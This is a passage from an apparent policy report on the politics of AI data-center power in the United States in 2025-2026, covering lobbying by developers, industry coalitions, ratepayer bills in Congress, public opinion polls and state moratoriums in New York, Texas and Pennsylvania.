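Exelon and the consumer advocates want FERC to change one auction. Frontier developers have asked the White House and Congress for much more, including federal land, faster permits and public money. Their requests and the coalitions they have joined show what they find hard to get on their own and who else wants the same things.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's requests

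In its July 2025 report, Anthropic proposed letting developers build data centers on land owned by the Defense and Energy departments. These sites would not need state or local zoning approval, a requirement Anthropic lists among the most common reasons energy projects fail. Power could come from other federal land nearby, mostly in the western states. Each project would still need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, but the government could study the effects of data centers in general before anyone chose a site, then reuse that work in each review.

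Anthropic also looked for ways to bypass the state regulators who normally approve power lines. A 2005 law lets the Energy Department join private companies in building lines in some western states. The department has concluded that state regulators have no authority over these lines, because Congress never waived federal immunity from state regulation. A 2021 law gives the department similar powers. Anthropic wanted the government to help utilities connect projects to the grid faster, and to require a connection only "as a last resort", for projects critical to national security. Anthropic wrote that the executive branch already had the legal powers it needed.

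OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy three months later. He asked for a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW the United States added in 2024. China added 429 GW that year, and Lehane called the difference an "electron gap". He also wanted FERC to connect data centers sooner if they can cut their demand. His model was Texas, where a project can connect before grid upgrades are complete if it agrees to use less power when the lines approach their limits.

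| Subject | Anthropic, July 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main number | 50 GW for American AI by 2028 | 100 GW of new capacity a year for all uses |
| Land | Leases on military and Energy Department land | Faster reviews for projects on federal land |
| Environmental rules | Advance review of data centers; faster procedures for national security projects | Faster air and water permits; uniform rules for backup generators |
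| Power lines | Energy Department partnerships that bypass state regulators | More power for FERC to overcome state refusals; federal loans |
| Connections | Help for utilities; compulsory connections as a last resort | National rules; faster connections for data centers that can cut demand |
| Public money | Loans and guarantees for makers of turbines and grid equipment | The same kinds of support, plus grants and a tax credit that would cover AI data centers |
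| Appeal to the government | Praise for President Trump's order on environmental reviews; competition with China | Praise for Trump's AI Action Plan; "American AI dominance" |

OpenAI's target of 100 GW of new capacity a year is far more than AI alone would need. On Anthropic's forecast, American AI would need about 35 GW more over three years, or about 12 GW a year. Even if all 100 GW came from solar farms, which might produce a quarter of their capacity on average, they would supply 25 GW, about twice what AI would need running at full power. Lehane wrote that the target would also replace retiring plants and meet everyone else's growing demand. Such a broad target would benefit almost every company that builds or supplies power plants, so it gives OpenAI many potential allies.

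On its own, the comparison with China is limited evidence about AI, because most of China's new power plants serve factories, homes and other customers. China added more than eight times as much capacity as the United States in 2024, yet according to Anthropic the United States accounted for almost half of the world's data center power use. The gap in new capacity is weak evidence that the United States is about to lose in AI, but better evidence that it could build faster.

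OpenAI's most valuable request may have been the tax credit, which Congress created to support semiconductor factories and originally set at 25% of a company's investment. If a credit at that rate applied to the full $50 billion cost of a 1 GW site, it would be worth $12.5 billion, enough to pay for nearly 24 years of electricity at $526 million a year. The actual value would depend on which equipment Congress allowed developers to count.

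Otherwise, both companies' requests about electricity were mainly for faster permits, power lines and connections. Anthropic also wanted developers, not ratepayers, to pay for the new lines. These requests fit the prediction that developers care more about delay than about price. They fit less well with the prediction that tenants would leave the lobbying to their landlords, since both companies made long, detailed requests of their own.

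Federal approvals would also give the federal government, which makes AI policy, more leverage over developers than any county has. A developer that feared federal pressure on its safety policies would have some reason to prefer county approvals. Neither company treated this as a serious drawback, perhaps because in 2025 they worried more about delay.

### How the requests fit the administration

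Both companies tailored what they wrote to the Trump administration. Anthropic praised Trump's "important work" on environmental reviews. OpenAI's Lehane thanked the science office and welcomed Wright's proposal for national connection rules, which was less than a week old. But OpenAI had already linked AI infrastructure to national security in November 2024, when Biden was still president and Trump had just won the election.

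Anthropic also disagreed with the administration on some points. It expected that solar power, batteries and geothermal might be the cheapest sources for AI training over the next few years, and warned that letting developers buy some kinds of power but not others could make American AI less competitive. It did not name the administration in the warning, but only weeks earlier Trump had signed the law that cut short the wind and solar tax credits. This is modest evidence against the prediction that a developer waiting for federal help would keep quiet about federal energy policy.

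OpenAI's letter covered AI policy as well as electricity. One of its four main requests was for the government to keep ensuring that frontier AI systems protect national security, partly by using AI in federal agencies. The officials who received the letter could make help with one kind of request depend on cooperation with the other, though OpenAI offered no such trade in the letter.

Google and Microsoft endorsed an early version of the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would press states to make large customers pay for the power plants and lines they need. Meta and Google reported lobbying on the bill. Lobbying disclosures list the bill but not the changes a company wanted, so Meta's filing reveals much less than OpenAI's letter. xAI has mostly dealt with state and county regulators over its turbines.

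### Counting lobbyists

Federal lobbyists must regularly file reports on the subjects they worked on. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) studied these reports in *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, which wants stricter AI regulation. They found 68 lobbyists who named data centers in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025. They also give the growth as 449%, but an increase from 68 to 400 is 488%.

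Cama (2026) reported in Politico's *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* that more than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups lobbied on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 in the same months of 2025.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanglis and O'Grady | People who named data centers at least once in a year | 68 in 2022 | Over 400 in 2025 |
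| Tanglis and O'Grady | People who named AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles | 1,332 in 2022 | 3,570 in 2025 |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | Pairs of lobbyist and client on the same three subjects | 1,672 in 2022 | 6,110 in 2025 |
| Cama | Organizations that lobbied on data centers from April to June | Fewer than 100 in 2025 | More than 200 in 2026 |

Lobbying totals depend on whether they count lobbyists or the organizations that hire them, because one lobbyist with ten data center clients could add ten to a count of organizations. On AI issues as a whole, the number of lobbyists grew by 168% in three years, while the number of lobbyist-client pairs grew by 265%, because more clients were hiring the same people.

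A keyword search misses lobbyists who describe their work in other words. As Tanglis and O'Grady point out, someone who reports working on "energy infrastructure" may be working on data centers. Federal reports also leave out much of the work at FERC and PJM, as well as lobbying of states and counties, which decide on zoning and many electricity rates. For example, former FERC chairman Richard Glick's consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, in PJM's discussions with its members. Election spending, including the AI industry's spending on fights over AI regulation, appears in separate records.

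The search can also overstate growth. "Data center" has become a common political term, so a lobbyist who once wrote "electric reliability" may now mention data centers while doing the same work. Congress has produced many more data center bills since 2025, which gives companies more to lobby on. Both counts measure public controversy as well as the industry's need for electricity.

Lobbying records do not show which side the lobbyists were on. The organizations Cama cites include the Sierra Club, which wants more disclosure of data centers' electricity and water use, and Food & Water Watch, which wants to stop new construction. The records also do not show how much anyone spent on the issue, because companies report a single total for all their lobbying. The utilities PG&E and Southern Company spent the most in the energy sector in the second quarter of 2026, at $3.5 million and $3.2 million,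 but these totals also include lobbying on wildfires, taxes and any other issues.

The largest technology companies had the most lobbyists working on AI issues in 2025. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Amazon 48 and Google 45. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are missing from Tanglis and O'Grady's list of top clients, which ends at 28 lobbyists. Company size and age probably explain this difference better than data center ownership does. The prediction that owners lobby more than tenants doesn't account for the absence of xAI, which trains in its own data centers.

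Cama writes that the lobbying has at least prevented a national ban on new data centers. That is hard to establish from disclosures, because many Democrats disliked the idea of a ban anyway and most Republicans were unlikely to support it. Elizabeth Whitney, who lobbies for public and cooperative utilities, told Cama that almost all her clients were now working on data centers. They wanted rules that would protect their existing customers and still let them serve data centers, so even a utility that welcomes data centers may lobby for terms that developers dislike.

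### Four coalitions

Developers have joined several groups that want faster construction, but these groups have different members and make different arguments.

| Coalition | Members include | Main aim | Public argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Coalition | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic | Favorable rules for data centers | Data centers are essential and will limit the effects on households |
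| AI Infrastructure Coalition, November 2025 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, ExxonMobil, NextEra, Duke Energy, Entergy, PG&E, QTS | Support for Trump's AI Action Plan; less scrutiny of the industry | Jobs and the race with China |
| AI Energy Management Alliance, September 2026 | Google, Nvidia, Emerald AI, Anthropic, Constellation, NRG, National Grid | Faster connections for data centers that can cut demand | Lower prices and a more reliable grid |
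| American Infrastructure Alliance, September 2026 | OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone, QTS, five building unions | State standards instead of bans on construction | Good jobs and responsible growth |

The AI Infrastructure Coalition comes closest to a general alliance between AI and energy companies. Its co-chairs are Kyrsten Sinema, a former independent senator, and Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman, and a longtime Republican strategist runs it. According to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies*, it represents companies at every stage of the business, from chipmakers and energy providers to AI model developers.

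The coalition's energy members fit the theories fairly well. Duke Energy and Entergy own regulated utilities that can profit from building both power plants and power lines. ExxonMobil sells natural gas, and NextEra sells power to Google. Exelon, whose utilities own power lines but not power plants, is not among the members Axios lists.

This coalition also connects electricity with other AI policy. Trump's AI Action Plan covers much more than power plants, and a utility that joins a group promoting the plan lends its name to all of it. Duke Energy may have joined for the power plants and accepted the rest without strong views on how to regulate AI models, just as an AI company may accept ExxonMobil's interest in gas. AI developers still gain allies on regulation who have no obvious reason of their own to care about it.

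*Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes the AI Energy Management Alliance as a relaunch of a largely inactive group that had represented companies paid to reduce demand. Its members have a narrower goal, which is to get regulators to connect data centers faster if they can cut their demand when the grid is short of power. Google has agreed with utilities around the country to make 1 GW of its demand flexible in this way.

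Power producers such as Constellation have mixed interests here. A data center that connects a year sooner buys an extra year's worth of electricity, and one that cuts its demand only when the grid is most strained still buys nearly all its power. But lower peak demand would also reduce the shortage that has raised capacity payments to existing plants. Constellation's membership suggests that it expects the additional sales to outweigh any loss in capacity payments, or that it wants to help write the rules.

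Emerald AI sells software that makes data centers flexible, so it would profit from such rules. Its chief executive, Varun Sivaram, says that only facilities whose cuts in power use are "verifiable and enforceable" should get the faster connections. The condition matters because a data center that broke its promise would be using power when other customers most needed it.

OpenAI asked for much the same rules in its 2025 letter, but it backs a different new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the alliance will start in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It wants to help state and local officials write standards for data centers in 2027 and hopes to avoid moratoriums in return. Its corporate backers are less varied than they look, because Blackstone, an investment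 company, owns the data center operator QTS, and SoftBank is OpenAI's partner in Stargate.

The alliance's own polling may explain why it prefers standards to outright opposition. In Ohio, 67% of those surveyed had an unfavorable view of data centers and 18% had a favorable one. Favorable views outnumbered unfavorable ones when the poll described data centers that pledged to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and pay taxes. A group that tests its own message is likely to get encouraging results, and voters may not believe the pledge when a company makes it.

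xAI and SpaceX are not listed as members in any published account of these four groups, though some of the lists are incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the main trade group but have taken leading or visible roles in different new groups. The need for electricity has therefore not united the frontier developers in a single alliance.

### Why building unions joined

The unions control skilled labor, another input that developers cannot quickly replace. OpenAI estimated in its letter that over five years its American construction plans would need about 20% of the country's existing workers in skilled trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics. If that estimate is roughly right, OpenAI needs good relations with these workers as well as with utilities.

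OpenAI partnered with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions, in March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the partnership aims to support union jobs and expand apprenticeships. Its first project is the Stargate site in Michigan, where the federation expects more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices to work. The federation says an agreement with the building trades will govern the whole project.

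Other developers followed with similar deals. In April, Microsoft and the federation offered construction workers free AI courses and credentials, building on earlier joint work, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). Meta announced a national partnership in August. The Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026) attributes the partnership to the relationship between the federation's president, Sean McGarvey, and Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, whose husband is a Republican senator from Pennsylvania.

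Union members build both the data centers and the power plants that supply them, so the unions can gain work from both. According to Fortune (2026), the federation had a record number of members and apprentices in 2025. McGarvey compared the growth to that of the 1950s, though he attributed it partly to Biden's subsidies for factories and clean energy. In return, developers get local allies whose members vote, can speak at hearings about their own jobs, and are probably more persuasive to a county board than an AI executive.

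This support is limited to construction. Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, wants states to limit how employers use AI to monitor workers, and also wants human oversight of health care decisions. The building trades unions belong to the AFL-CIO, so the electricians' union can campaign with OpenAI for data centers while its federation campaigns for restrictions on AI. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human safety operator in every autonomous truck.

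Arthur Wheaton, a labor researcher at Cornell, told Bomey that unions tend to support technology that comes with training and does not replace jobs. Data centers create work for construction workers, but the models they run might replace drivers and office workers. OpenAI's alliance with the building trades may therefore help it get sites but not help it much against AI regulation. Those unions have asked for work and training, not for changes to how OpenAI builds or tests its models.

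### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The industry's allies split when Congress had to decide which customers should pay for new power plants and lines. The Ratepayer Protection Act, from Republican Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democrat Kathy Castor of Florida, would require states to consider making large customers pay the full cost of the plants and lines they need. Its first version covered any project with a peak demand of 100 MW or more, which would have included some steelworks and other factories.

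The Data Center Coalition supported an earlier, broader version of the Ratepayer Protection Act. It turned against the bill when the leaders of a House committee narrowed it to data centers just before the committee voted in July 2026. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) quotes the coalition's president, Josh Levi, who objected that the bill now singled out his industry and left households exposed to the costs of other industries. Steelmakers and a group of large industrial electricity users welcomed the change. The committee approved the bill 52 to 0.

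The extra cost to data centers could be small. Suppose a data center and a steel mill each need $50 million of grid upgrades, and the data center accounts for a fifth of the region's demand. The data center pays for its own upgrades under either version. Under the second, it also pays $10 million toward the mill's upgrades if the state spreads their cost over all customers. A data center that earns $10 billion a year earns $10 million in about nine hours. Data center companies may worry more about the precedent, because once a law names one industry, Congress can tighten the rules for that industry alone.

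Four large technology companies had made the same complaint about AEP Ohio's tariff. Developers seem willing, at least in public, to pay for their own upgrades, but they want other large customers to face the same terms. Manufacturers don't want those terms applied to them. They could be natural allies of data centers in campaigning for more power plants, but they compete with data centers for electricity and don't want to share the blame for higher bills.

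The dispute also put Google and Microsoft in an awkward position. They are two of the best-known members of the Data Center Coalition, which opposed the bill, but both had endorsed the earlier version and neither had publicly changed its position by late July. A trade group's statement is therefore a poor guide to what each member wants.

The House passed the narrower bill by 417 to 3 on September 16. All three opponents were progressive Democrats, and many Democrats who voted for it wanted something stronger, as Portuondo and Davidson report in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (2026). The next day Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, blocked an attempt to pass it in the Senate without a recorded vote. He said the bill did not go far enough, and he offered an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate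 Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026).

On September 30 a Senate motion to take up the bill won 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted in favor. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and that the Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying Republicans a success before the election. The bill has not advanced since. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

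Schumer had a point about the bill's weakness, because states would have to begin considering the standard within a year and finish within two, but could then reject it. Gold (2026) explains in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* that Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates. Many states were already adopting special tariffs for large customers. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" that trend, Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

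Google and Microsoft therefore gave up little by endorsing the bill early. It would not have bound any state, and Trump had already asked companies to accept the same principle in his voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The endorsements show that the companies wanted to be seen covering their own costs, but not how much they would accept if the payments were compulsory.

### The GRID Act and its rivals

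Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut have proposed a much harsher measure, the GRID Act, which would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the existing grid and give existing data centers ten years to switch. Davidson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources*, calls it the first bipartisan proposal in this Congress to rein in AI infrastructure.

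| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Evans and Castor; Jon Husted in the Senate | Make states consider charging data centers for the plants and lines they need | Passed the House; blocked in the Senate on September 30, 2026 |
| GRID Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Require data centers to use power from outside the grid | Sponsors asked for a committee hearing in September 2026 |
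| GRID Savings Act | Heinrich | Tell FERC to make large customers pay for certain grid upgrades | In committee in September 2026 |
| DATA Act | Tom Cotton | Exempt data centers with separate power systems from power regulations | In committee in September 2026 |
| Power for the People Act | Chris Van Hollen | Keep data center costs off households and small businesses | In committee in September 2026 |

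The GRID Act would split developers from the utilities that usually support them. A utility that wants to build power plants and lines for a gigawatt customer would lose that customer. The act would also hurt owners of operating nuclear plants whose contracts depend on delivering power over the grid, as Talen's new contract with Amazon does. Turbine makers and gas suppliers would gain, at least until turbines sold out.

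Households might not gain as much as the sponsors hope. Off-grid data centers would stop competing for PJM's capacity and would need no new public power lines. But they would also stop helping to pay for existing lines, leaving other customers to cover the cost. They would still compete for natural gas, and higher gas prices raise electricity costs for everyone.

Cotton's DATA Act would allow a similar off-grid arrangement but not require it. Pacifico's planned off-grid campus in Texas suggests that some companies would choose this option. A developer that can get turbines may be glad to avoid the wait for a grid connection, but the GRID Act would stop the projects of developers that cannot get them. Developers are therefore likely to support off-grid power if it is optional and oppose any requirement to use it.

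According to Cama, more than a dozen lobbying filings mentioned the GRID Act in the spring of 2026, compared with about three dozen for the Ratepayer Protection Act. The GRID Act probably got fewer mentions because it was less likely to pass, since companies tend to focus on bills that are advancing. Portuondo, Davidson and Acharya report in *Senate roadblock sparks new competition over data center bills* (2026) that after Heinrich blocked the House bill, Hawley and Blumenthal asked the energy committee for a hearing and a vote on theirs.

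Heinrich is better placed to advance his own bill, the GRID Savings Act. According to *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* (Siegel, 2026), he planned in August to push it if Democrats retook the Senate, which they did in November. The bill would set FERC rules where the House bill only advises states, and it would encourage large technology companies to pay for transmission upgrades. State regulators who opposed Wright's plan for national connection rules may object to Heinrich's bill too. Developers could find it easier to accept if paying for the upgrades brought them faster connections.

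A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would directly tie data center construction to AI policy by stopping all new data centers until the country has AI safeguards. Congress, unlike a utility or a county, could both impose such a condition and judge whether developers had met it. New York has since become the first state to pause large data centers, but by late July neither party's congressional leaders had endorsed a national halt.

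## What polls, ballots and state reversals show

Three large states restricted new data centers in the summer of 2026. New York acted first. Texas and Pennsylvania, whose governors had recently welcomed such projects, followed within five weeks. Public opinion turned against data centers over the same months, and polls suggest why.

### How opposition grew

In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that 71% opposed it and 27% favored it. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49% opposed in a survey that ended the same month (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*).

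The gap comes mostly from the answer choices. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed local data centers, and about 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost the same share as in Gallup's poll. Gallup's figure probably includes many people with only a mild opinion, although 48% of its respondents said they were strongly opposed.

When Annenberg asked again between June 16 and July 19, opposition had risen 12 points to 61% and support had fallen from 21% to 14%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in opposition, because the margin of error is 3.5 points for the survey and about 5 points for a change between two surveys of that size. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed.

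Other pollsters found the same trend with different questions. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home in October, up from 28% in January. The Pew Research Center asked whether data centers are mostly good or mostly bad in several areas. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) lists results for five areas, and the share answering "mostly bad" rose in all of them. In Ohio, an Emerson College poll in April found that 55% opposed a data center near them and 27% favored one, according to Pluribus News.

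| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Jones) | March 2–18 | US adults | A data center for AI in your area | 71% oppose, 27% favor |
| Emerson (Pluribus News) | April | Ohio | A data center near them | 55% oppose, 27% favor |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area, with a neutral option | 61% oppose, 14% support |
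| Pew (Kennedy) | July 20–August 9 | 10,548 adults | Mostly good or bad for home energy costs | 50% mostly bad, up from 38% in January |
| POLITICO | October | US adults | A data center within three miles of home | 50% oppose |

### Bills, neighborhoods and AI itself

Electricity bills explain only part of the opposition to data centers. In Pew's survey, the share who thought data centers were bad for the quality of life nearby rose 19 points, from 30% to 49%, while the share who thought them bad for home energy costs rose 12 points. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Harvard's Salata Institute, 2026) had reached a similar conclusion in April, based on polling by the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. A developer that paid for all the power plants and power lines it needed would still have to answer complaints about noise, water and land.

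Seb Wride of the polling company Public First, which ran a survey with the technology think tank ITIF, said that opposition to data centers reflected "growing concern about AI in general". According to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), he described developers as being on the front lines of an argument about how fast to move on AI.

Annenberg's results count against that explanation, at least for the recent rise. Between spring and summer, the share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed (42%, then 39%), and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%. People who used AI heavily were much less pessimistic about it than people who never used it (29% against 54%), but nearly as likely to oppose a local data center (60% against 64%). If dislike of AI were the main cause, the gap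 in opposition should have been larger. Proposals for nearby data centers may still have given people who already disliked AI a new way to act on that dislike.

The argument that developers use most in Washington, that data centers help America compete with China, seems to win them little local support. The Center Square's *Poll* reports a June survey of registered voters in which 54% thought more data centers were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% thought them important for national security and competition with China. The question made people choose between the two views, and some respondents were volunteers from an online panel, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion.

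### What a message test can show

The industry's own polls show that data centers are unpopular. The American Infrastructure Alliance's Ohio poll found that 67% viewed them unfavorably and 18% favorably. The alliance also paid for an August survey in Indiana, where nearly three in four residents opposed new construction and 19% supported it, according to Gerber (2026), in *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails*. These figures are believable because the alliance had no reason to exaggerate its members' unpopularity.

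The poll's more hopeful result was that opinion in Ohio reversed once the questions included promised benefits. A national poll that Semafor published on October 15 had a similar result. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that AI companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay for electricity costs and reduce local environmental impacts.

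Both polls are message tests, in which a pollster typically asks for an opinion, gives people a statement or a promise, and asks again. The policy group Rainey Center, for example, told voters that many data centers fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years. Afterward 37% called themselves more supportive and 6% less, a "net shift" of 31 points. Most people (57%) did not report moving in either direction, and someone who went from strongly opposed to somewhat opposed counts as more supportive, so the figure does not mean that 31% of voters changed sides.

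In a stronger version, pollsters give the statement to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves. This avoids asking the same people twice, which may lead them to guess what answer the pollster wants. Both versions can show which promises people care about and that many opponents would accept a data center on some terms, but not whether people will hear the promise outside the survey, believe it when a company makes it, or still be persuaded after a neighbor argues the opposite.

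Message tests also tend to favor what the sponsor sells. In July 2025, Clayco, a construction company that builds data centers, found that 73% of Americans would support a data center within 20 miles if it brought jobs, investment and tax relief (MBA NewsLink's *Clayco Survey*). Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the clean energy group Climate Power, found voters very receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar. Both results could be genuine, since the questions let people imagine a data center that comes with something they already like.

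In March 2026 seven companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits them to paying for the power and grid equipment their data centers need. The signers included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, while Anthropic made a similar promise separately, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Data Center Core Messages Responses May 2026* (2026). The Rainey Center measured a net shift of 22 points when it told voters about the pledge. But Annenberg's surveys, a rougher though more realistic test, showed opposition rising by 12 points in the months after the companies signed. Many people had probably never heard of the pledge, and others may not have trusted it because it is not binding. Opposition might have risen faster without the pledge.

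### An early warning from Georgia

Georgia's voters elect their utility commission, and in November 2025 two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, defeated Republican incumbents with more than 60% of the vote each. No Democrat had won a statewide race for a state office there since 2006. Johnson and Hubbard had campaigned on rising electricity bills while Georgia Power was planning a large expansion for data centers.

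The result showed opposition to higher bills more clearly than opposition to data centers. Much of the earlier increase had paid for fuel and for the Vogtle nuclear plant, which Georgia Power planned long before the AI boom. The vote also did little to slow the expansion at first. Republicans kept a 3–2 majority, and in December, before the winners took office, the commission approved about 10 GW of new capacity. But politicians elsewhere had seen incumbents lose badly over electricity, which had rarely decided elections before.

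### New York pauses permits

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62, which pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use or could use 50 MW or more. The order exempts smaller facilities, such as those that serve hospitals and universities, Quartz (2026) reports. In May, data center requests totaling nearly 12 GW were waiting for connections in New York, and more than 8 GW of that had arrived in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters.

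The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June, according to *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026). Hochul had not signed that bill when she issued her order. A governor can change such an order without going back to lawmakers.

During the pause, which is due to end by July 2027, the state is to write rules that protect the environment and ratepayers. The rules will include a "Generic Environmental Impact Statement" with consistent standards for companies, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). This resembles the advance federal review that Anthropic proposed in 2025. New York's version could speed up permits after the pause if developers can meet the standards.

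Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) that "the real worry in the industry isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent" it could set for other states. By then, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills. Only those in New York and Maine had reached a governor, and neither governor had signed.

Local officials can still scrutinize projects below the 50 MW threshold. DataBank pointed out that its 15 MW expansion in Orangetown was exempt from the order, but the town's planning board voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review, the Rockland County Business Journal reports.

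### Texas stops the queue

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had been what Nichols calls a cheerleader for data centers. But in June 2026 he asked the legislature to pass laws in 2027 requiring data centers to pay for their own grid connections, use closed-loop water systems and file annual reports. He also wanted to end their sales tax exemptions, according to The Real Deal's *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations* (2026).

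He went further on August 3. In a letter, he directed the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to stop approving new data center connections until they had audited every project in the queue. The letter is not a law and does not ban construction, but the governor appoints the utility commissioners, so they have good reason to comply.

ERCOT's queue had grown to 474 GW of requests, more than five times the highest demand Texas has ever had, with about 90% of it for data centers (Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*). That is roughly 427 GW, over eight times what Anthropic forecast all American AI would need in 2028. Most of these projects cannot be serious. When AEP Ohio made large customers commit money, its list of requests fell by more than half. An audit that removed speculative projects in Texas could help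 the developers that remain.

To pass the audit, a developer must disclose its tax breaks, its power and water use, its own generation, its efforts to limit effects on the community, and who owns the site. Regulators should refuse a connection to any project that fails, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which also reported that nobody knew how long the audit would take. Abbott set no end date. Data centers that already operate can continue, according to Linklaters, so the halt does not affect the part of Stargate's Abilene site now running. A campus with its own gas plant and no grid connection, such as the one Pacifico plans in Pecos, would not need the approvals that Abbott stopped.

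Webb (2026) reports in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that developers and their critics were still working out the consequences the next day. Abbott's tone remained harsh, and later in August he said that data center companies had "dug their own grave". The American Infrastructure Alliance responded with advertising instead of a public fight. Nichols reports that one of its ads appeals directly to Abbott and tells viewers that Texas can protect "what matters" and still build.

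### Pennsylvania sells speed for commitments

Governor Josh Shapiro welcomed a $20 billion investment by Amazon in 2025 (PhillyVoice, 2026). In February 2026 he announced standards for data centers covering energy costs, openness with communities, jobs and the environment. These standards, the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Requirements, are unrelated to the GRID Act in Congress. The state House passed a bill based on them, but the Republican-controlled Senate declined to act (Columbia Gorge News, 2026). Shapiro then issued an executive order on August 18.

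The Pennsylvania governor's office announced that the state would consider permit applications only from developers that made a legally binding commitment to the standards (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026). The order itself, *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), is less strict. For new sites above 25 MW, a developer that signs a binding agreement can have its applications reviewed while it is still seeking local approval, and can receive its permits one at a time. A developer that refuses can still apply, but the state will not begin its review until the project has every local zoning approval and any water permits it needs, and will issue no permits until it has reviewed every application.

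In both cases the state will issue nothing until the local authorities have approved the project. This effectively gives townships a veto, which may matter more than the standards. Aton and Marshall (2026) conclude in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* that the order stops short of a moratorium but will halt projects that local officials oppose.

Shapiro is offering everyone else speed in return for commitments. Developers that care more about delay than price should usually accept. The state's sales tax exemption for data center equipment will now also depend on meeting the standards, which gives them a second reason to do so. The order applies only to applications filed after it took effect, so projects that had already applied can avoid the new conditions on those permits.

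Shapiro had less power over electricity itself, because the state utility commission would have to adopt the rules he wanted. The order directs his special counsel to press the commission to make data centers pay for their grid connections and for PJM's backstop purchase. It also calls for rules that would cut power to data centers before other customers in a shortage, unless the data centers had paid for enough new capacity to cover their whole demand.

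Shapiro said only five of the more than 100 proposals in the state had the permits they needed to begin operating, according to Axios' *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026). As in Texas, a crackdown on speculative projects does limited harm to a company with money, land and a customer. A week later, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) listed unions and industry leaders among the order's supporters, including Sean McGarvey, whose federation of building unions has partnerships with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

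| State | Legal instrument | What it covers | What must happen before approvals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Executive Order 62, July 14 | State environmental permits at 50 MW or more | The state writes new rules | Due to end by July 2027 |
| Texas | Governor's directive to regulators, August 3 | New data center connections to the main grid | Regulators finish an audit and the project passes | No end date set |
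| Pennsylvania | Executive Order 2026-05, August 18 | State permits above 25 MW | Local approval; a binding agreement brings faster review | In effect until a governor changes or withdraws it |

### What the governors asked for

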